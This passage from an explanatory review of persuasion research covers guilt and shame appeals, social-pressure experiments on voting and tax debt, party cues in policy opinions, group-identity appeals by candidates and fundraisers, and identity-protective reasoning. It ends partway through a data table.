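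Agrawal and Duhachek tested whether a message can evoke guilt without shame, or shame without guilt. They rewrote a real advertisement against heavy drinking in two versions, one in which other people watched the drinker's disgrace and one in which other people suffered because of the drinking. Neither version contained the word "guilt" or "shame". Each of the 75 participants saw one version or no advertisement, then rated either their shame or their guilt from 1 to 5.

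| Version | Average shame | Average guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Others watch | 3.56 | 2.88 |
| Others suffer | 2.80 | 3.88 |
| No advertisement | 2.07 | 2.59 |

Each version mainly raised the feeling it was meant to raise, but people who saw the guilt version also reported more shame than people who saw nothing. Each average comes from only 12 or 13 people. A writer can probably shift the balance between the two feelings but can't count on producing guilt alone.

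### How much guilt appeals persuade

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) pooled 26 studies, with 7,512 participants in total, that compared a guilt appeal with an emotionally neutral control. The average effect was g = 0.19 (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28).

That figure mixes several outcomes, including how guilty people felt. Guilt rose by 0.46, intentions by 0.29, behaviour by 0.16 and attitudes by 0.14, while beliefs and other thoughts didn't change (−0.01). Leaving out felt guilt makes little difference to the total, because the null results for beliefs offset it. Weighted by number of results, the average for attitudes, intentions and behaviour is about 0.20. Behaviour changed a little over half as much as intentions, the same ratio that Webb and Sheeran found, although here the two figures come from different studies.

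The results also vary a great deal. Peng and colleagues estimate the variance of the true effects at τ² = 0.24, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.49, compared with roughly 0.39 for fear appeals. If the effects follow a bell curve, about 35% are below zero. Some of that spread may come from combining different outcomes, but a charity still can't reliably predict the effect of a single guilt appeal.

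There is also little evidence that the effect lasts. It averaged 0.21 in the 23 studies that measured outcomes immediately and 0.13 in the two that measured them within a week. In the one study that measured them later, it was −0.03.

An earlier review of health research, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (2018), pooled eight studies with 2,061 participants and reported r = 0.49, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.64. This converts to a d of about 1.1, nearly six times the average in the later review. Peng and colleagues found no effect in health (−0.01), but they had only two health studies, and their outcomes included beliefs as well as intentions.

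The 0.49 may not measure the effect of messages. The title refers to the effectiveness of guilt, not of guilt appeals, and a researcher could calculate such a number in two ways. She can randomly assign people to read a guilt appeal or a neutral text and compare their intentions, or she can ask everyone how guilty they feel and correlate the answers with their intentions. The second method can produce a strong correlation even if the text changed nobody's mind. For example, drivers who already think texting at the wheel is wrong may feel guilty when they read about it and intend to stop, while other drivers feel no guilt and don't intend to stop.

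It is unclear from the review's abstract which method its eight studies used, but the size of the result suggests that correlations of the second kind contributed to it. A message that works by making people feel guilty would not normally change their intentions more than it changes their guilt, and an effect of 1.1 is over twice what Peng and colleagues found for guilt. Peng and colleagues also object that several of the eight studies never tried to make anyone feel guilty. At least one of those studies varied what people believed about social norms.

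If 0.49 is the correlation between guilt and intentions, the figures fit together quite well. Another review, discussed below, found that stronger guilt appeals raise guilt by r = 0.29. If guilt causes the intentions and the message has no other effect, then the message changes intentions by

0.29 × 0.49 ≈ 0.14,

or d ≈ 0.29, which is exactly what Peng and colleagues report for intentions. The exact match is luck, and the assumption that guilt causes the intentions is doubtful.

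### Whether guilt does the persuading

Researchers have long disagreed about how much guilt persuades best. Some found that more guilt persuades more, others that persuasion rises and then falls as guilt increases, much as Janis had argued about fear. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021) tested both ideas on 26 studies that varied the intensity of guilt appeals. More intense appeals made people feel guiltier (r = 0.29, from 24 studies), but the review found neither a linear nor a curved relationship between the amount of guilt they caused and how much they changed attitudes or intentions.

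This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it compares studies that differ in topic and audience as well as in guilt. A comparison of two dozen studies can also easily miss a real relationship. Anger may be one reason why persuasion would not increase with guilt. In the eight studies that measured anger, the guilt appeals raised it by r = 0.24, almost as much as they raised guilt. If the messages that provoke the most guilt also provoke the most anger, their effects on persuasion could cancel out.

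An older and much smaller analysis by O'Keefe, which Peng and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. In five studies, more explicit guilt appeals persuaded less than subtler ones (r = −0.26). A guilt appeal therefore seems to persuade slightly better than a neutral message, but making it more intense or explicit doesn't reliably help and may reduce that advantage.

Two reviews of experiments, one by O'Keefe and one by Boster and colleagues, found that people were more likely to agree to a request after they had done something wrong (r = 0.28 and 0.26). Peng and colleagues excluded these experiments because something other than guilt may explain the compliance. The experiments also differ from guilt appeals because someone who has just harmed another person needs no convincing that it happened, while the reader of a leaflet can dispute the accusation.

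### Blame and repair

Peng and colleagues found that guilt appeals telling readers they caused the harm had almost no effect, even though guilt, by most definitions, requires a sense of responsibility.

| Feature of the guilt appeal | Studies | Mean g |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the reader | 12 | 0.08 |
| Describes the suffering without blaming the reader | 14 | 0.36 |
| Victim is the reader or someone close | 8 | 0.20 |
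| Victim is a stranger | 9 | 0.15 |
| Victim is an animal, the environment or other | 8 | 0.27 |
| Recommends a way to repair the harm | 23 | 0.22 |
| Recommends none | 3 | −0.20 |

One explanation is that people can feel guilty without having done anything. Survivors of disasters and layoffs often do, and so may someone with a full fridge who sees a photograph of a starving child. Psychologists call this existential guilt. Another explanation is that people will admit they caused harm but reject the blame, because they had a good reason or think the harm was trivial. In Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*, the communication scholar Robin Nabi recommends writing that "we" need to act instead of "you", to avoid casting the reader as the villain.

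These comparisons are less solid than Peng and colleagues suggest. They report all of these differences as statistically significant, but their test probably checked whether the averages differ from zero, not from each other. The same test also gave a significant result for studies that recruited people online, at universities and in the community, whose average effects were nearly identical at 0.19, 0.19 and 0.20.

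Their combined analysis is a better guide because it considers all the features together and allows for several results coming from one study. Blaming the reader probably reduces the effect, with an estimated drop of 0.28 (interval for the change −0.60 to 0.04). Closeness to the victim makes no clear difference. Recommending a remedy raises the effect by an estimated 0.56, but the interval is wide (−0.44 to 1.56) because only three studies left the remedy out.

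The case for offering a remedy rests more on theory and individual experiments. Scientific American describes one in which about 400 people saw posters against texting while driving. All the posters were designed to induce guilt, and some also told drivers to silence their phones because this could save lives. Like an efficacy statement in a fear appeal, this addition made people less defensive and strengthened their intention not to text.

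The remedy also has to be manageable. Nabi's example is a parent whose smoking puts a child at risk of asthma. Telling him to "just quit" may be asking too much, but he can start smoking outside tonight. Even then, a direct demand can undo the benefit. Graton and Ric, whose experiments Peng and colleagues cite, found that guilty people noticed and liked subtle hints about making amends. But an explicit request for money can make people feel coerced and produce reactance.

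### The few experiments on shame

Only a small number of experiments have tested shame appeals, many of them with students. Several compare shame with guilt but include no neutral message, so they can't show whether shame persuades anyone.

Turner, Paquin and Boudewyns (2013), in *Shame-Free Guilt Appeals*, randomly assigned people to read one of two advertisements promoting tests for sexually transmitted diseases (STDs). Each was a multiple-choice question about what or who would give your partner an STD, with "all of the above" circled as the answer. According to Scientific American, the options in the guilt version described behaviour, such as "someone with forgetful behavior", while those in the shame version described character, such as "a selfish person". Both versions also listed someone who hadn't been tested.

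Readers of the shame version felt more ashamed and angrier, and more of them thought the advertisement was trying to manipulate them. The more shame people felt, the angrier they were and the more manipulative they found the advertisement, while guilt wasn't associated with either. That fits the theory, but the shame version is also harsher, since most people would rather be called forgetful than selfish. Some of the anger may be a reaction to the insult, and might have been just as strong without any shame. Anger at an advertisement also doesn't show that fewer people would get tested.

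Duhachek and colleagues argue that shame can persuade if the rest of the message suits it. They describe two posters from the campaign The Other Hangover. In the guilt poster, a woman holding a drink tries to hit another woman, under the line "'But I was drunk,' doesn't repair the friendship." In the shame poster, a woman undresses in a bar, under the headline "Reputations aren't drunk-proof."

One proposal is that guilty people want to put things right, so they respond to what they could gain ("Drink responsibly and remember a great time with friends"). Ashamed people are thought to be preoccupied with threats to themselves, so they respond to what they could lose ("Drink irresponsibly and risk doing something you'll regret"). Messages that match the person's emotion in this way are supposed to be easier to take in and therefore more persuasive.

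In the first of three experiments, 95 students saw an advertisement that appealed to guilt or shame and mentioned either gains or losses. They rated how likely they were to binge drink that year, and the researchers later timed how long the students looked at alcohol advertisements. Guilt appeals worked better when they mentioned gains, and shame appeals worked better when they mentioned losses. The other two experiments supported the explanation.

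But the result depends on an interaction, which takes a large sample to detect. By the formula used for threat and efficacy, the standard error with 95 people is 4/√95 = 0.41, so the experiment had an 80% chance of finding the interaction only if it was about d = 1.15, which is very large for a change of wording. The true interaction is probably much smaller than the one found in the students. The experiment also had no neutral message, so even the better-matched shame advertisement may have had no effect.

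The earlier work by Agrawal and Duhachek gives a reason to expect shame to fail with the people who drink most. In their first full experiment, 478 students wrote about a time they had felt extreme shame or extreme guilt, or about an ordinary day. They then saw either the shame or the guilt advertisement from the pilot study. Students who already felt ashamed or guilty planned more binge drinking after the advertisement that appealed to the same emotion than after the other one. Elsewhere in the paper, Agrawal and Duhachek measured what people drank and found the same pattern. They think people try to avoid feeling even worse by denying that they could cause the harm the advertisement shows.

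One example is a patient who is ashamed of being in an alcohol treatment programme and receives leaflets designed to make him feel more ashamed. Anyone who runs a shame campaign against a stigmatised habit faces the same difficulty, because many of the people it targets already feel ashamed.

Whether guilt or shame works better may also depend on how people see themselves. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Unlocking the power of guilt and shame* summarises four studies of health messages in which guilt worked better on people who see themselves as independent, and shame on people who see themselves as closely connected to others. If these findings hold up, the standard advice to avoid shame may apply less well to some audiences.

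### When other people can see

A persuader can also tell other people what someone has done, without trying to change that person's opinion of themselves. Governments have long done this. Until recently, Italy posted the names of non-voters outside town halls, and the Indian city of Bangalore sent drummers to the homes of people who refused to pay their taxes.

In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) tested whether social pressure gets people to vote, using 180,002 Michigan households before the August 2006 primary. Eleven days before the vote, they mailed about 80,000 of the households one of four letters, all of which told people to do their civic duty. They then used public records to see who had voted.

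| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Reminder of civic duty only | 31.5% |
| Adds that researchers will check whether recipients vote | 32.2% |
| Shows whether each member of the household voted in 2004 | 34.5% |
| Shows the household's and the neighbours' voting records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated chart after the election, so the family or the whole street would know who had not voted. The neighbours' letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points, which Gerber and colleagues describe as more than any previously tested mailing and about as much as door-to-door canvassing. Each extra vote cost $1.93, compared with roughly $20 for canvassing.

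A rise in turnout from 29.7% to 37.8% corresponds to a d of about 0.2 on the scale used for attitudes, which is about the same as the average guilt appeal. But this effect came from a single sheet of paper in a real election, and was measured using official voting records.

Gerber and colleagues explain the result by extending a standard model of why people vote. In their version, a citizen votes if

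pB + β₁D + απ + β₃πD > C.

Here p is the chance that one vote decides the election and B is what the citizen gains if her side wins. Since p is nearly zero, pB hardly matters. D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, π is the chance that others will find out whether she voted, α is how much she cares about that, and C is the trouble of voting. The reminder of civic duty is meant to increase D, and the neighbours' letter mainly increases π. Someone who thinks primaries are pointless has a low D but may still vote to avoid a blank space next to her name, without changing her opinion of voting.

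The last coefficient, β₃, is negative if being watched weakens people's own wish to do the right thing, a common worry about shaming. In that case, publicity could stop the most dutiful citizens from voting. Gerber and colleagues used past voting as a rough measure of duty and found that publicity had about the same effect on regular and occasional voters, which implies that β₃ is about zero.

The researchers didn't ask recipients what they felt or believed, so the experiment doesn't show whether shame made them vote. The neighbours' letter also told people how many others on their street had voted, which may persuade without any threat of exposure. The researchers left out everyone who hadn't voted in the 2004 general election, so the results don't cover habitual non-voters.

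J-PAL, a network of researchers who run policy experiments, reports in its summary *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* that the letter still raised turnout in three later elections, including a primary two years afterwards, but had no effect in the presidential election of November 2008. Many recipients rang the number on the letter to demand removal from the list. A political party that used the method would have to worry about how they would vote as well as whether they would vote.

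The letter that only mentioned civic duty is a moral appeal, a message that invokes an obligation without threatening to expose anyone. It raised turnout by 1.8 points, and small gains seem to be typical. The University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact* (2026) describes a meta-analysis by Sylvia Xu and colleagues that found a small positive effect on behaviour across subjects such as vaccination and the environment. The appeals worked better when they mentioned that most people comply and when they stressed what is wrong with not complying rather than what is right about complying, and they worked less well when the language was pushy.

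This doesn't contradict the finding that blame weakens guilt appeals. A message can call littering wrong without accusing the reader of it.

Xu and colleagues found no condition under which moral appeals had a negative effect on average. As with fear appeals, individual messages can still backfire. In *When Moral Appeals Backfire and Discourage the Adoption of Plant-Based Meat Alternatives* (2026), an appeal to animal welfare made people who weren't very attached to meat more willing to buy plant-based meat, but made others less willing.

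Voters tend to agree that voting is good, but people who have owed tax for years may care less about what is expected of them. Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, wrote to 34,334 people whose names, addresses and debts the states of Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin had already published online. The researchers also told some recipients' neighbours about the online list. The letters were otherwise identical, so these recipients had the same reasons to pay as the rest, except that they had more reason to think their neighbours would find out.

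Among people who owed between $250 and $2,273, telling their neighbours about the debt raised the share who had paid it off ten weeks later by 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the average rate. It had no measurable effect on those who owed more. Perez-Truglia and Troiano conclude that there is a limit to what people will pay to protect their reputation. But only Kentucky listed debts under $2,500, so nearly all the people with small debts must have lived there, and the effect might differ elsewhere.

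Adding a reminder of interest and penalties to the letter raised repayment by 0.7 points, whatever the size of the debt. Telling debtors that others nearby owed more made no difference, so the lists probably don't reassure them that everyone else is worse.

The experiment measures the effect of making an existing list more visible. The list itself may well have a larger effect, because tax agencies have to warn people before publishing their names, and anyone who dreaded the exposure could pay then. The people who received the researchers' letters had not done so, and those in Kentucky had been in debt for 2.7 years on average.

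## Appeals to group identity

The Michigan voters and the tax debtors were under pressure from neighbours who might find out what they had done. A group can also influence people who have nothing to hide, simply because they belong to it. A persuader can use a group cue, which tells people where their group stands ("Republicans back this bill"). A candidate can name the group and promise to serve it, for example by saying she will put workers first. Or a campaign can send a messenger who resembles the audience, such as a young woman to talk to other young women. These techniques have very different effects in experiments. Party cues can greatly shift opinions on an unfamiliar policy, and naming a group usually makes a candidate more popular with it. Matching the messenger's age, gender or race to the listener's seems to add little or nothing.

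### Why a group's position might matter

Suppose a Democrat decides to support a welfare bill after hearing that her party does. She may be using the party as a shortcut. She has no time to read the bill, and other Democrats share most of her values, so their verdict is a reasonable guess at her own. Or she may be following a norm, because she thinks of herself as a good Democrat and this is what good Democrats support.

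Cohen argues in *Party Over Policy* (2003) that a party's position may also change what a voter takes a policy to be. He builds on experiments from 1948 in which the psychologist Solomon Asch told students how their peers felt about "politicians". Students who heard that their peers approved thought of statesmen like Franklin Roosevelt, while those who heard the opposite thought of corrupt machine politicians. Their peers' opinions had changed what the word referred to. In the same way, a Republican who learns that his party backs a job training scheme may think of the skills it teaches, but he might have called it a handout if he had heard that Democrats backed it. Cohen expects this to happen only when the policy is open to interpretation and the group is relevant to it. He would not expect it with abortion, because most people settled long ago what it means to them, or with kitchenware,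 because political parties are not relevant to it.

The explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who uses her party as a shortcut should need it less once she has read the bill. If she is following a group norm, it should matter most when she is thinking of herself as a Democrat. If the party's position changes what she takes the bill to mean, she should read it just as carefully and describe it differently afterwards.

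Self-categorisation theory, which John Turner and others set out in 1987, explains when group norms influence people. People sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they think of themselves as members, they see themselves as interchangeable with the others and take on the group's views, which the theory calls depersonalisation. The situation determines which group they have in mind, if any. In *Selective Self-Categorization*, Wyer (2010) gives the example of a university professor who is likely to think of herself as a professor when she discusses grading with students, but not when she discusses dog obedience with them.

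The theory implies that people should find messages from their own group more persuasive. In 1990, Diane Mackie and colleagues found that arguments about whether colleges should stop using the SAT, an admissions test, persuaded students more if they came from a student at their own university than from one elsewhere. The researchers first concluded that people pay closer attention to arguments from their own group, so good ones persuade them. Later experiments led them to limit this explanation to cases where people don't yet know their group's position. People who already know it often just adopt it.

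Wyer tested whether the group has to be relevant to the issue. She gave 95 American students a message that supposedly came from their own political party or the other one. It argued for or against either legal euthanasia, which students were expected to see as a party matter, or a longer university degree, which they were not. The students then rated their support from −3 to +3. The party made no difference to their views on degrees, but it made a large difference on euthanasia:

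| Message on euthanasia | From own party | From the other party |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 1.69 | −0.88 |
| Against | 0.00 | 1.75 |

Each average comes from about a dozen people, and euthanasia differs from degree requirements in many ways besides its political relevance. Wyer reports that a second experiment also supported her prediction. No group read the message without a party's name on it, so neither the table nor the comparison behind it shows that people were drawn towards their own party. Students who read the other party's case against euthanasia supported euthanasia as strongly as those who read their own party's case for it. Some of them may have been reacting against the other party.

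### The same welfare policy under different parties

Cohen's experiments are the best-known evidence that a party's position can outweigh a policy's content. For the first, Cohen chose 48 liberal and 31 conservative students who identified strongly with their side and cared about welfare. The students thought the study was about memory for current events. They read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare proposal.

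Half of them read about a generous plan that paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, and help with housing and day care. The rest read about a stringent plan that paid $250 a month, covered only part of the family's medical insurance and stopped for good after a year and a half. No real American programme was more generous than the first or more stringent than the second. The report also said either that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, or the reverse, and it quoted a politician from each party. Students rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

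| Plan and supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, Democrats in favour | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, Democrats in favour | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, Republicans in favour | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, Republicans in favour | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Both groups supported whatever their party supported. Liberals rated a plan 5.46 on average when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 when Republicans backed it and 2.69 when Republicans opposed it. Answers within each group varied by about one point, so the effect size (d) is above 2. This is far above the average of 0.29 for fear appeals, but Cohen compared party support with party opposition, among people he had selected for their partisanship.

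The students had noticed the content, though. Conservatives liked the generous plan better than the stringent one when Republicans backed both. Cohen hadn't predicted this, and suggests that people may trust a party more when it goes against its usual line.

The first study couldn't show what students would have thought without hearing from their party. In the second, Cohen had 54 liberals each read about either the generous or the stringent plan, with or without the parties' positions. Among those who weren't told the parties' positions, the generous plan got more support (4.75 to 3.31). Among those told either that Democrats backed the stringent plan or that Republicans backed the generous one, the stringent plan got more support (5.00 to 3.20). Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

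The students might have been responding to good arguments in the politicians' quotations, so Cohen ran a smaller experiment with 29 liberals in which he removed the quotations and gave only the percentages. Support for the generous plan fell from 5.20 without party information to 4.07 when Democrats opposed it, which works out to a d of about 1.2. The students sealed their answers in unmarked envelopes, so they probably weren't just trying to look loyal in front of the researcher. This is evidence against the simplest version of the norm explanation, in which people say what their group wants to hear, but not against depersonalisation, because someone who has taken on the group's view will hold it in private too.

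### Whether partisans stopped reading

The third study tested whether people had used their party's position as a shortcut. A liberal who reads only that Democrats want to pay $250 a month might assume that Republicans want to pay even less, and support the plan as the better of the two. To avoid this, Cohen showed 31 conservatives the generous and stringent plans side by side. Without party information, they preferred the stringent plan (4.71 to 3.00), but when told that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the stringent one, they preferred the generous plan (5.00 to 3.57).

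If the students had used their party's position to save effort, they should have read the plans less carefully once they knew it, but they didn't appear to. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their effort at 6.29 with party information and 5.85 without it, and they remembered about ten details of the plans in both cases. The results didn't support Cohen's own explanation either. If the party had changed the meaning of the plans, students should have listed more favourable thoughts about the plan it supported, and they didn't. With 28 usable participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference in how carefully students read or in how favourable their thoughts were.

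In the fourth study, Cohen found the change in meaning. People's attitudes followed their party's position because it changed what they assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought it served. This is the main evidence for his explanation over the other two. But people could also use a party's position to infer facts about a policy. Someone who reads that Democrats support a harsh-looking plan might sensibly infer that the report has left out something good about it.

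### Whether they noticed

The students said their party had influenced them little. In the first study, they rated how much several factors had contributed to their opinion, from 1 (none) to 7 (a great deal). They gave the details of the plan 5.71 and their own philosophy of government 5.88, but what the typical Democrat or Republican believes only 3.25. Yet the details had not moved their opinions toward their philosophy at all. Participants expected other people, especially their political opponents, to follow a party.

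Cohen describes this as blindness to group influence, which is a little stronger than his figures support. A rating of 3.25 is low but well above "none". In the second study, students who had read their party's position rated its influence 0.55 points higher than those who hadn't, and in the envelope experiment the gap was 0.56. Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are in the direction expected if people were partly aware of the influence, and neither experiment was large enough to rule that out. People do seem to have greatly underestimated the influence.

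### When the policy gets more space

In Cohen's studies, only one or two paragraphs of the report described the plan. The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) describes two experiments that gave people much more information, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults instead of a few dozen committed students.

Participants in Bullock's experiments read a news story about a change to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Ten of its sixteen paragraphs were about the policy. In the first experiment, the bill either extended coverage to nearly 100,000 people in Wisconsin or took it away from the same number. Some participants read nothing about the parties, and others learned how lawmakers had voted, for example that 80 of 89 Democrats supported the bill and 62 of 69 Republicans opposed it. Bullock kept the arguments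 the same whichever party made them.

To compare results from different scales, Bullock expresses each change as a percentage of the largest change possible. On a scale with k points, that is

Effect = 100 × (change in average rating) / (k − 1).

In Cohen's first study, reversing the parties' positions moved liberals by 2.31 points and conservatives by 2.80, an average of about 2.56, or 43% of the scale's 6-point range. In Bullock's experiments, the same reversal moved people by only 9% to 11%. Switching the policy from an expansion of benefits to a cut moved them by 21% to 28%, so people still took in the content when they knew the parties' positions.

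The appendix also gives results from earlier experiments by Arceneaux, Berinsky, Rahn, and Riggle and colleagues that varied both party and policy:

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of policy content | Effect of party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, welfare plans | 28 to 79 students per study | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Bullock, health coverage | 2,473 and 3,713 adults | 21–28% | 9–11% |
| Arceneaux, a candidate | 1,126 adults | 4% or 28%, depending on the issue | 17% or 27% |
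| Berinsky, a military intervention | 4,019 adults | 5–12% | 12–22% |
| Riggle, one candidate | Students | 23% | 3% |
| Riggle, two competing candidates | Students | 1–2% | 10% |
| Rahn, candidates without party labels | 162 students and other adults | 11–14% | |
| Rahn, candidates with party labels | Same participants' pool | 1–6% | 7% |

These studies don't show whether party or policy matters more in general. The result depends on how far apart the researchers set the two policies and how clearly they stated the party's view. Berinsky, for instance, switched both parties' stated positions from opposition to support, which is a stronger signal than one party's vote. But the policies in Cohen's studies were further apart than any in real life, so a weak contrast can't explain why policy content mattered so little there.

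A likelier reason is that Cohen's participants were strong partisans, and people with weaker ties to a party have less reason to follow it. His studies were also small enough that they could have exaggerated the effect, but not so small that chance could explain all of it. Both the shortcut explanation and Cohen's own would predict a larger effect when a report is short, because it leaves more for the reader to fill in. Rahn's and Riggle's results suggest that the task matters too. In Rahn's experiment, a party label made people pay less attention to candidates' policies. Riggle's students relied on labels mainly when comparing two candidates, which takes more effort than judging one.

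More recent research by Ryan McKay and a colleague, described in NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), also found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to follow their party. Encouraging them to think harder about politics had no measurable effect. In the experiment by Arceneaux and Vander Wielen described earlier, people who thought harder did follow the arguments more, but it may be difficult to get people to think that way by asking them to. Cohen's students followed their party even though they were already reading closely.

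All these experiments used policies or candidates that were new to participants. Following one's party on a new bill is also different from rejecting a known fact to avoid opposing the party.

### Candidates who name a group

A candidate who says that politicians should do more for workers is claiming to be on their side, often without offering a policy. This is different from telling workers where their group stands. Two survey experiments with British adults measured what candidates gain from such claims and whether they lose other voters.

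In January 2021, 1,500 people rated an invented parliamentary candidate from 0 to 10. The control group learned only the candidate's name and party, either Labour or Conservative. Others also read a statement that politics had paid too much attention to businesses and that the candidate would better represent workers. This statement raised the rating by 1.61 points (d = 0.70) among people who considered themselves working class, and by d = 0.39 among everyone else. Similar statements about small towns and rural areas, and about people without degrees, raised the rating among the groups they named without lowering it among other voters. A promise to young people didn't change the rating among people under 35 and lowered it among older people, especially those over 65. The effects on how likely people said they were to vote for the candidate were weaker.

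In June 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 people and a shorter statement that didn't mention a rival group. They tested appeals to the working class, rural people, non-graduates, women, the elderly and ethnic minorities. On average, an appeal raised the candidate's rating by 1.2 points among members of the group and 0.6 among everyone else.

These figures overstate the effect of naming the group. The control group read only the candidate's party, so almost any pleasant promise might have raised ratings. A statement that appealed to all groups at once also raised ratings substantially, whether or not people belonged to any particular group. The part of the effect that depends on membership is the difference between members and non-members, 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 points.

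Self-categorisation theory suggests that people who care most about a group should respond most to hearing it named. The results give this only modest support. The appeal raised the candidate's rating by about 1.0 point among members who said the group was unimportant to their identity and 1.4 points among those who said it was very important, a difference that could be due to chance. Strength of identity mattered more among outsiders, whose ratings rose by a point if they cared little about their own group but barely changed if they cared a great deal.

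Opinions about what the group deserved made a much larger difference. Participants had rated whether each group's living conditions were better or worse than it deserved. Among outsiders who thought a group was doing far better than it deserved, an appeal to that group lowered the candidate's rating by 1.8 points. Among those who thought it was doing far worse, the appeal raised the rating by 2.0. Even members marked the candidate down by 0.7 if they thought their own group was doing far better than it deserved, although very few people held that view. The researchers didn't assign these opinions at random, so other differences between people could account for part of the pattern. But it could explain why appeals to workers did so little harm. Most outsiders seem to have agreed that workers deserved better, so they could approve of the promise as fair even though it wasn't made to them.

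### Fundraising for and against

Rating an invented candidate costs nothing. Lawall, Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Political Identities and Costly Political Action*, tested whether identity appeals make people give money. During the 2019 British general election they worked with a political party, which they had agreed not to name, and randomly divided 89,941 of its supporters into five equal groups. One group received no email. The others received a request for a donation that stressed what "we all have in common" and appealed to one of four identities:

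- supporters of the party ("Let's win as" followed by the party's name for its supporters)
- opponents of a rival party
- Remainers, who wanted Britain to stay in the European Union
- opponents of Brexit ("Let's Stop Brexit - together")

Lawall and colleagues then checked the party's payment records. Within a week, 398 people who received the anti-Brexit email had donated, compared with 352 in the group that received no email. The other three emails did no better than sending nothing.

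Lawall and colleagues describe the anti-Brexit result as a 15% increase, based on a rise of 0.3 percentage points from a base of 2%. The raw counts give 13%. With about 18,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 0.55 points, so the result is statistically significant only by a looser standard than usual (p < 0.1). The anti-Brexit group gave 2% more money in total than the group that received no email, a difference well within the range of chance. In an exploratory analysis, only people who had never donated before responded to the email.

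The comparisons between emails are statistically firmer. Hostile emails produced more donors than positive ones, by 0.2 points after one week and 0.3 points after two. The emails about Brexit accounted for the whole difference. Those opposing Brexit did 0.5 points better than those appealing to Remainers. Hostility to the rival party made no difference. Lawall and colleagues expected Brexit to be the stronger theme because it had divided the country into two camps, whereas people can spread their dislike over several rival parties.

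Part of that 0.5-point gap needs another explanation. The anti-Brexit email beat no email by only 0.3 points, so the Remainer email must have done about 0.2 points worse than no email. That shortfall isn't statistically reliable, but if it is real, much of the hostile email's advantage came from the weakness of the friendly one. "Stop Brexit" also names a goal that the election could decide more directly than "win as Remainers" does, so some donors may have responded to the urgency of the cause and not to a shared dislike. In a separate survey of 987 supporters, the largest share read the "we" in the anti-Brexit email as people who identify as anti-Brexit. This shows that they recognised the identity, but not that it led anyone to give.

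### Messengers who resemble the listener

PoliSciData's *Shared Demographics Don't Boost Persuasion in Political Conversations* summarises a 2024 paper in which Broockman, Kalla and colleagues combined eight randomised experiments where people discussed one of four political topics with a stranger. Across 6,139 participants, being of the same age, gender or race as the stranger didn't meaningfully increase how far the conversation changed people's minds. Campaigns often assume that canvassers are more persuasive when they share these traits with the person at the door, and many of the practitioners and scholars the researchers surveyed expected this too.

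Broockman and colleagues think a speaker's traits matter less when listeners think through what the speaker says, as they have to in a conversation. The students in Mackie's study, who were more persuaded by someone from their own university, were reading and didn't have to reply. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Cohen's study read carefully and still followed their party.

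Self-categorisation theory suggests another difference between sharing a party and sharing a trait such as age. A party takes positions on welfare, so its members can learn from it what people like them think. Fifty-year-olds have no agreed position on most political questions, so a fifty-year-old voter can't learn one from a canvasser of the same age. By the same reasoning, a shared trait might help when the conversation is about that trait, as when one woman talks to another about maternity care. An average over four topics can't show whether this is so, but it suggests that campaigns gain little by paying to recruit canvassers who match each voter.

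## Resistance when a belief marks group membership

Partisans disagree about policies, but also about questions that evidence could answer, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. One explanation is identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. Experiments support a modest version of this idea. In two careful studies, people trusted evidence more or read it correctly more often when it suited their own side, a difference of about nine percentage points. Later tests have given little support to the bolder claims that the best reasoners are the most biased and that corrections make partisans believe a falsehood more strongly.

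### Why someone might be better off wrong

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) starts from what an ordinary person gains and loses by holding a belief. A mechanic in a town where nearly everyone thinks climate change is a hoax, for example, has only one vote and one car, so his opinion has no effect on the climate and nobody is worse off if he is wrong. But if he tells people at work that climate scientists are right, his friends may trust him less and some customers may go elsewhere.

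The arithmetic resembles that of voting. An accurate belief pays off for him only if

pB > S,

where p is the chance that his opinion changes policy, B is what the better policy would be worth to him, and S is what he loses by dissenting. Since p is nearly zero, even a small S is enough to make the group's view the better choice.

The mechanic doesn't have to make this calculation consciously. Kahan and colleagues describe a psychological defence that steers people away from beliefs that could lose them other people's support. Clever people have the same incentive, and they are better at finding evidence for the group's view and faults in a study that contradicts it. If everyone reasons this way, the country can't agree on facts that affect everyone, but no individual would gain by stopping.

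Kahan and colleagues think this resistance occurs only when a fact has become a symbol of group loyalty, which is rare. For example, Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from what people say to what they believe. The mechanic could avoid trouble by privately accepting the science and keeping quiet. Cohen's students followed their party even when their answers were sealed in envelopes, so group loyalty can affect private opinions too. But they were judging an invented policy and didn't have to deny a fact.

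### The same numbers about skin cream and gun control

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results to interpret. Some people read that it came from a trial of a cream for skin rashes. Others read that it compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) gives an example of the gun table:

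| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
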